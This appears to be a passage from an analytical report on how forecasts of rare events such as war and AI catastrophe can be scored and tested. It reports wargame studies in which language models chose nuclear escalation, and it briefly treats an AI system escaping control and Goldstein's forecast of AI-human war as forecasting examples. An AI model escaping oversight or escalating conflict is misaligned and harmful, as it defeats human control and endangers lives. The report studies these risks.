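The first term is the same for every forecaster, so only the second depends on the forecast. If the true chance is 2%, a forecast of 1% is worse than a forecast of 2% by 0.01², or 0.0001.

The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. The table shows how much worse several forecasts score, on average, than a perfect forecast when the true chance of the event is 2%.

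| Forecast | Expected loss, Brier score | Expected loss, logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0004 | Infinite |
| 0.1% | 0.00036 | 0.041 |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.004 |
| 4% | 0.0004 | 0.006 |
| 10% | 0.0064 | 0.051 |

A 0% forecast for the war scores no worse than a 4% forecast under the Brier score. The logarithmic score is better suited to catastrophes because it heavily penalises forecasters who give a tiny probability to something that then happens. But a single wrong forecast of 0% permanently ruins a forecaster's average logarithmic score, so organisers need to set a minimum forecast above 0%.

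Neither score makes up for the shortage of events. Whenever no war happens, the forecaster who said 1% beats the one who said 2%, even if 2% is correct. Over 20 independent questions, there is a 67% chance that no war happens and the worse forecaster wins. To have an 80% chance of showing that 2% is the better forecast, with a 5% risk of a false positive, a researcher would need roughly 4,800 questions using the Brier score and 3,900 using the logarithmic score. The average gap between the two forecasters is much larger under the logarithmic score, but so is the random variation in that gap.

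### Measures of ranking

The area under the curve, or AUC, is a common measure of how well forecasts rank cases. It is the probability that a randomly chosen case in which the event happened received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen case in which it didn't. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect ranking gives 100%.

Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of war in five crises at 1%, 2%, 4%, 8% and 16%, and only the crisis at 8% ends in war. That crisis ranked above three of the four peaceful ones, so the AUC is 75%. Multiplying every probability by five would leave the AUC unchanged but worsen the average Brier score from 0.175 to 0.211.

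The Brier score can also hide skill at ranking. Suppose half of all crises have a 1% chance of war and the other half 3%. A forecaster who can't tell them apart and says 2% every time has an expected Brier score of 0.0196. One who can tell them apart and correctly says 1% or 3% has an expected score of 0.0195. Their AUCs are 50% and 63%.

AUC therefore suits direction claims and rankings, and the Brier and logarithmic scores suit absolute forecasts. Because AUC depends only on the order of the forecasts, it can't test a claim that one group of crises is three times as dangerous as another. The researcher has to count the wars in each group and compare the rates. A model can also have a high AUC and still be useless for estimating absolute probabilities. Williford and Atkinson's model reached 94% but predicted over ten times as many disputes as occurred. AUC also depends on which cases the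 researcher includes. Adding hundreds of pairs of states that could never fight raises the AUC without improving the forecasts for cases where the outcome is in doubt. If Gartzke is right about the limits of prediction, the AUC should fall close to 50% once only those doubtful cases remain.

### How long a comparative claim takes to test

Suppose somebody claims that AI will double the rate of war. If wars are independent, the square root of the number that occur is roughly normally distributed with a standard deviation of one half, whatever the rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise by a factor of r at the 5% level, a researcher has to wait until the old rate would have produced about

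[(1.645 + 0.842) / (2(√r − 1))]²

wars. The first number is the threshold for a 5% test that looks only for an increase, and the second provides the 80% chance of success. For a doubling, the answer is nine.

| Rise in the rate | Wars expected at the old rate | Wait at one war every two years | Wait at two wars per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 31 | 61 years | 1,530 years |
| 2 times | 9 | 18 years | 450 years |
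| 3 times | 2.9 | 6 years | 144 years |
| 5 times | 1.0 | 2 years | 51 years |

The first rate is close to the historical rate for all wars between states, and the second is close to the rate for great-power wars. The approximation is good for a doubling, where an exact calculation gives a 79% chance of detection with a threshold of 15 or more wars, but it becomes rougher as the counts get smaller. Even a five-fold increase can take a long time to detect if the event is rare enough. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expected certain AI capabilities to raise the annual risk of a large human-caused epidemic from 0.3% to 1.5%, and testing that forecast would take about 340 years.

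These waits also assume the researcher knows the old rate exactly. A researcher who has to estimate it from an earlier period of the same length will take twice as long to detect a doubling. Clustering causes a similar delay. If each independent war set off exactly one other, 18 wars would contain only as much information as nine independent ones. *Testing the Power-Law Hypothesis of the Inter-Conflict Interval* (2023) finds that the intervals between conflicts from 1814 to 2014 follow a power law, which implies bursts of fighting between long gaps. Its model treats each pair of states separately, though, so the bursts may partly average out across the world.

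A researcher could shorten the wait by making the same claim about many kinds of event, such as wars, coups and attacks on power grids, and pooling the events. The expected number of events would then reach nine sooner, but the result would apply to the whole collection and might be weak evidence about war.

### The dispute over the long peace

The relative peace since 1945 shows how slow such tests are in practice. *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2018) found that this peace would have to last at least another 100 to 140 years to count as a statistically significant trend, according to University of Colorado Boulder's *Nothing unusual about 'the long peace' since WWII* (2018).

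Clauset reached this figure by assuming that large wars would continue at their post-war rate, and extending the record until it contained fewer of them than 95% of the histories he simulated with constant risk. In his later chapter, he adds that the wait would have been only a few decades shorter if no large wars had occurred after 2003.

Clauset's test would probably miss a halving of the risk. According to the formula above, detecting one takes about 112 years of data, long enough to expect 18 large wars at the pre-1940 rate, and he had 64 years of post-war data. He told Nautilus that a model with more information, such as where wars were fought and why, might reduce the time needed somewhat.

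Other statisticians have looked for a change with more sensitive methods. Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, analysed the full distribution of battle deaths in the same 95 wars instead of concentrating on the largest. They found evidence of a change, most likely in 1950. Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019), in *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, found changes around 1910 and 1950, as well as in the 1830s and 1994. Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) supports Clauset's view, with an estimated average wait of 136 years for a conflict with at least 10 million casualties. At that rate, 70 years without one would be about 60% likely.

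These findings do not necessarily conflict, because Nygård and colleagues tested whether the sizes of wars changed, which can happen without any change in how often wars start. Their date for the change is not very firm, since PRIO reported that an earlier version of the analysis put it at 1965, during the Vietnam War. *Pi-Change* (2026) reanalysed battle deaths using the two world wars as likely dates for a change. It kept the two main breaks and dropped several others, although a method that starts from those dates is more likely to find breaks near them. *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (2026) adds data on how often certain words appear in print, which helps only if language and battle deaths changed at the same moment. The paper calls this a strong assumption.

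The evidence for some change around 1950 seems reasonably good, but historians have had 75 years to look for it and could choose the date afterwards. Anyone who predicts that AI will change the rate of war should name the starting year now, because a researcher who can try every year from 2015 to 2040 will too easily find an apparent break in one of them.

### Conditional forecasts are only half testable

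Suppose a forecaster gives war a 2% chance if two rivals sign an AI treaty and a 6% chance if they don't. If they sign, only the 2% forecast is scored. Someone who answered 2% and 60% would get the same score, so scoring never tests the risk ratio, which the questions were meant to estimate. The forecaster also has little reason to think hard about an unlikely condition. If the treaty has a 5% chance of being signed, there is a 95% chance that the forecast assuming it won't be scored.

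Both answers can be tested if the condition varies across many cases. For example, if half the governments in 200 border disputes used AI to analyse intelligence and half did not, a researcher could compare the two groups. Researchers can't make this comparison for the pace of AI progress, because they will have only one world to observe.

Even a perfectly scored pair of conditional forecasts can't show what the condition causes. In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad and colleagues therefore suggest asking what would happen if the government imposed a policy immediately and everything else stayed the same. This is a better question, but the answers can't be checked against actual events.

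### Reciprocal scoring

One way to score forecasts of rare events is to compare forecasters with each other. The organiser divides people with strong forecasting records into separate groups and asks each person to predict another group's median forecast. If everyone expects the others to research the question carefully, the best strategy is to do the same and report an honest estimate.

Forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing with each other may agree without doing careful research. Suppose three forecasters are asked how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, and they win a prize only if they all give the same number. They could all say zero without doing any work, or all say 100 million after a quick search, and none of them could gain by changing only their own answer. Karger and colleagues show that this problem disappears if the others know that one forecaster always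 works hard and expect careful research to lead everyone to the same number.

They tested the method in June 2021 by asking 1,284 members of the public ten questions about subjects such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices, with answers that would be known within a month. One randomly chosen group could win prizes for accuracy under the Brier score, another could win them for matching the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and a control group could win them only by lottery. The table gives each group's median error, measured in standard deviations from the control group's average. More negative numbers are better.

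| Group | Error in the central estimate | Error across the whole range of estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Reciprocal scoring | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Control | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Reciprocal scoring did about as well as the Brier score on the first measure and slightly but significantly worse on the second. Both methods did better than offering no incentive. This is good evidence that reciprocal scoring makes people try harder, but the questions were about ordinary events over a few weeks. On a question about war in 2060, the superforecasters may all be wrong in the same direction, and reciprocal scoring would then reward people for sharing their mistake.

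The method also discourages people from using information that others lack. Karger and colleagues reply that if each member of a group of 50 has an independent 10% chance of finding a given fact, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. But it may be impossible for anyone in the other group to find out a secret about a military AI system.

In a second study, two teams of about a dozen accomplished forecasters predicted each other's estimates of how 11 policies and two combinations of policies would affect COVID-19 deaths. The teams largely agreed, and Karger and colleagues think the teams' recommendations look sound in hindsight. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend the approach for long-range dangers too, though they acknowledge that the gains may be modest and limited to planning one to five years ahead.

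### Short-term questions linked to long-term risks

Another approach is to find questions that will be settled within a few years and on which people with different long-term forecasts disagree. Suppose a forecaster thinks the risk of an AI catastrophe this century is equally likely to be 10% or 1%, which averages 5.5%. She gives a serious escape by an AI system before 2029 a 60% chance if the higher figure is right and a 20% chance if the lower one is. Her estimate should rise to about 7.8% if the escape happens and fall to 4% if it doesn't.

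Events can show whether she was good at predicting escapes, but not whether she was right to put the chance of an escape at 60% under one view and 20% under the other. If an escape were equally likely under both, seeing one should not change her estimate. The best link between the views and the event is therefore one that people on both sides accept beforehand.

The record so far is short. The laboratory trial of AI assistance in biology was a question of this type, and most forecasters adjusted their long-term estimates slightly after seeing the result, which suggests they took the link seriously. No one will know for decades whether people who do well on such questions also do well on the long-term ones.

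### Conflict forecasting competitions

Researchers who forecast armed conflict already test their models on events that have not happened yet. The VIEWS project runs the best-known competitions. In its latest round, teams predicted the number of deaths from state-based conflicts in every country for each month from July 2024 to June 2025. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (2024) describes 24 entries from 13 teams. Each entry gave a range of possible death counts, and the organisers planned to compare the entries with the Uppsala Conflict Data Program's best estimates and with simple benchmark models.

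*Forecasting Densities of Fatalities from State-based Conflicts using Observed Markov Models* (2024), which describes one of the entries, explains that teams had to submit their forecasts by the end of June 2024 and that the organisers then stored them securely, so nobody could adjust a model after seeing the result. The previous competition had asked for forecasts of changes in the number of deaths, without the emphasis on uncertainty. Both papers show that the test was fair, but they came out before the forecast period ended and so can't show whether the elaborate models beat the simple ones.

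Simple benchmarks are hard to beat in conflict forecasting because most countries have no battle deaths in most months, and a country at war this month is usually at war the next. A rule that repeats last month's figure will be right or nearly right most of the time, but it cannot predict a new war.

The choice of score can hide this failure. Suppose one war kills 6,000 people a month and another begins and kills 100 in its first month. If the organisers square the errors, a model that is 10% out on the large war loses 360,000 points, while a model that predicts no deaths in the new one loses 10,000. A team could win by tracking existing wars closely and never anticipating a new one. Forecasters of AI and war mostly want to know about new wars, so they should ask organisers for separate results on outbreaks.

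A competition like this could also test a comparative claim about AI. If countries' use of military AI affects their risk of war, a model that includes this use should forecast war more accurately than an otherwise identical model that doesn't. One year is probably too short for this test, given the nine-war calculation, but the organisers could repeat the comparison every year.

### Language models in simulated crises

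Simulations can produce thousands of crises in a week. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns with no human players. On every turn, each side announced an intention and secretly chose an action that could differ from it. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

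| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The percentages are based on 14 appearances by each model, counting both sides when a model played itself. Claude used tactical weapons in 12 and GPT-5.2 in nine. If the two were equally willing to use them, chance would produce a gap at least that large more than a third of the time. The last column is also misleading on its own, because Payne programmed random accidents that replaced a player's choice with a more violent one, and these accidents caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars. Only Gemini chose all-out war. How often all-out war occurred therefore depended heavily on a setting that Payne chose.

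Two other results are more informative. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. And GPT-5.2, which was cautious in games without a deadline, escalated much further in games with one. Its median peak escalation per game rose from 175 to 900 on a scale where 1,000 is all-out war, and its win rate rose from zero to 75%. As Payne notes, the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain some of the change.

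*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used single questions instead of games. It gave eight models 151 scenarios, varied the country and the wording, and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, the share of answers that recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM. That share averaged 31% when the model was advising North Korea and 10% when it was advising the United States. Nearly all of these answers recommended threats, and every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers.

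That is hard to reconcile with Payne's results. If a model had an independent 2% chance of using a nuclear weapon on each turn, it would do so in about 28% of 16-turn games, not 64% to 86%. Players in a long game react to each other's threats, so the turns are not independent, and some of the models are different versions. But the comparison shows that these percentages are a poor guide to the chance of nuclear use outside the test. The answers are also unstable. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions, and in 24% a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs but not others.

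The direction of an effect seems steadier than its level. Chupilkin (2025), in *The Prompt War*, asked five older models to rate, from 0 to 100, whether to order an invasion in 640 variations on five scenarios. Average scores ran from 2.1 for GPT-4o to 39.1 for Claude Sonnet 3.5. Yet strong public support and a high chance of victory were the main influences on nearly every model. In the main experiment, with GPT-4o mini, they raised the score by about 26 and 23 points. (Claude Sonnet 3.5 was the exception, since a better chance of victory made it less willing to invade.)

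### What the simulations show about real wars

A difference between two models is good evidence about which would give more aggressive advice on similar questions. Its effect on war depends on whether leaders ask for that advice and follow it. Suppose leaders consult a model in 10% of crises and follow its recommendation in a fifth of those. Replacing a model that recommends nuclear threats or attacks 8% of the time with one that does so 23% of the time would then add such actions in 0.3% of crises. If leaders consulted and followed a model in every crisis, the replacement would add them in 15%. Neither assumption about how much leaders rely on models comes from the simulations.

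A researcher can claim that AI advice is more dangerous than human advice only if people face the same scenarios. Jensen and colleagues had no human group, and they point out that some differences between countries may be sound strategy. They describe an earlier American-Chinese wargame by Lamparth and colleagues in which models could be more aggressive than national-security experts. Comparing models with experts is the right test, but experts in a game know that nobody will die. If people choose nuclear weapons in 10% of games and models in 20%, the risk ratio of 2 applies to real crises only if playing a game raises both rates by the same factor.

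In RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, Leo Keay thinks Payne's abstract scenarios offer limited insight into real escalation. In his own simulations, which include a conflict over Taiwan in 2030, nuclear weapons tend to appear when a side is about to lose the conventional war, not when the state itself is collapsing. He reached similar conclusions from exercises with human players, but the agreement counts for less because he gave the model material that included lessons from wargames. Keay says he aims to explore possible paths to war, not to predict it, and this seems the best use of simulations for now. They can reveal a danger that nobody had considered, such as the effect of a deadline, and researchers can then look for it in real crises.

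### Lesser disputes and near misses

Real disputes that stop short of war avoid the artificiality of a game and are much more common than wars, but they may have different causes. *Can trade and security alliance help reduce interstate war?* reran an earlier study of militarised disputes with war as the outcome instead, and found no effect. It cites another study in which economic links were associated with disputes but made no difference to the risk of war. Wars are so rare that the null result may be partly due to a lack of data. Still, trends in disputes and wars can diverge: Clauset notes that military disputes seem to have become more common, although he found no change in large wars. If AI doubled the number of border incidents, that would be some evidence of a greater risk of war, but it would not show that the risk had doubled.

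Near misses are even more common. American early-warning systems produced 1,152 false alarms between 1977 and 1984, or 144 a year, so a doubling of the rate would be detectable in just over three weeks. But the risk of accidental war is the number of alarms multiplied by the chance that each leads to war. If AI doubled the number of alarms but halved that chance by helping officers dismiss them, the risk would stay the same.

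A count of near misses adds little to an estimate of absolute risk. When n trials produce no disaster, a standard rule puts the chance per trial below 3/n with 95% confidence. For 1,152 alarms over eight years, that is at most 0.26% per alarm, or 0.375 wars a year at 144 alarms a year. Someone who knew only that eight years had passed without a nuclear war would calculate the same limit, 3/8. To learn more, a researcher has to study how close each alarm came to causing a launch, for example by recording how many independent safeguards failed. A rise in the share of alarms that got past two safeguards would be more worrying than a rise in the total.

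### A checklist for comparative forecasts

Almost any outcome is consistent with the claim that AI makes war more likely. The table uses a rounded historical rate to restate the claim as one that could fail a test.

| What the forecaster should state | Example |
|---|---|
| Baseline | One new war between states every two years |
| Outcome | At least 1,000 battle deaths within twelve months, under the Correlates of War rules, as judged by a panel named in advance |
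| Period | January 2027 to December 2044 |
| Expected size | The rate doubles, giving about 18 wars instead of nine |
| Observation that would count against it | Ten or fewer wars |

If the rate had doubled, there would be only a 3% chance of ten or fewer wars, compared with 71% if it hadn't changed. Fifteen or more wars would be strong evidence of an increase. A count from 11 to 14 would be inconclusive, and the forecaster should say so beforehand.

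A doubling would not show that AI was responsible, since many other things will change by 2044. To test whether AI was responsible, the forecaster would need a baseline of similar disputes in which the governments made little use of AI, and would have to define "little use" before knowing which disputes became wars.

Goldstein's forecast of a war between AI systems and humanity has no past rate to put in the first row, and waiting to see whether the war happens would defeat the purpose of forecasting it. Part of his reasoning could still be tested. He expects people and AI systems to disagree unusually widely about who would win a conflict. Researchers could ask both to predict the winners of simulated cyber contests between them, and ask teams from rival governments to do the same for contests with each other. If people and AI systems consistently disagreed no more than the rival teams did,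 that would count against this part of his argument.
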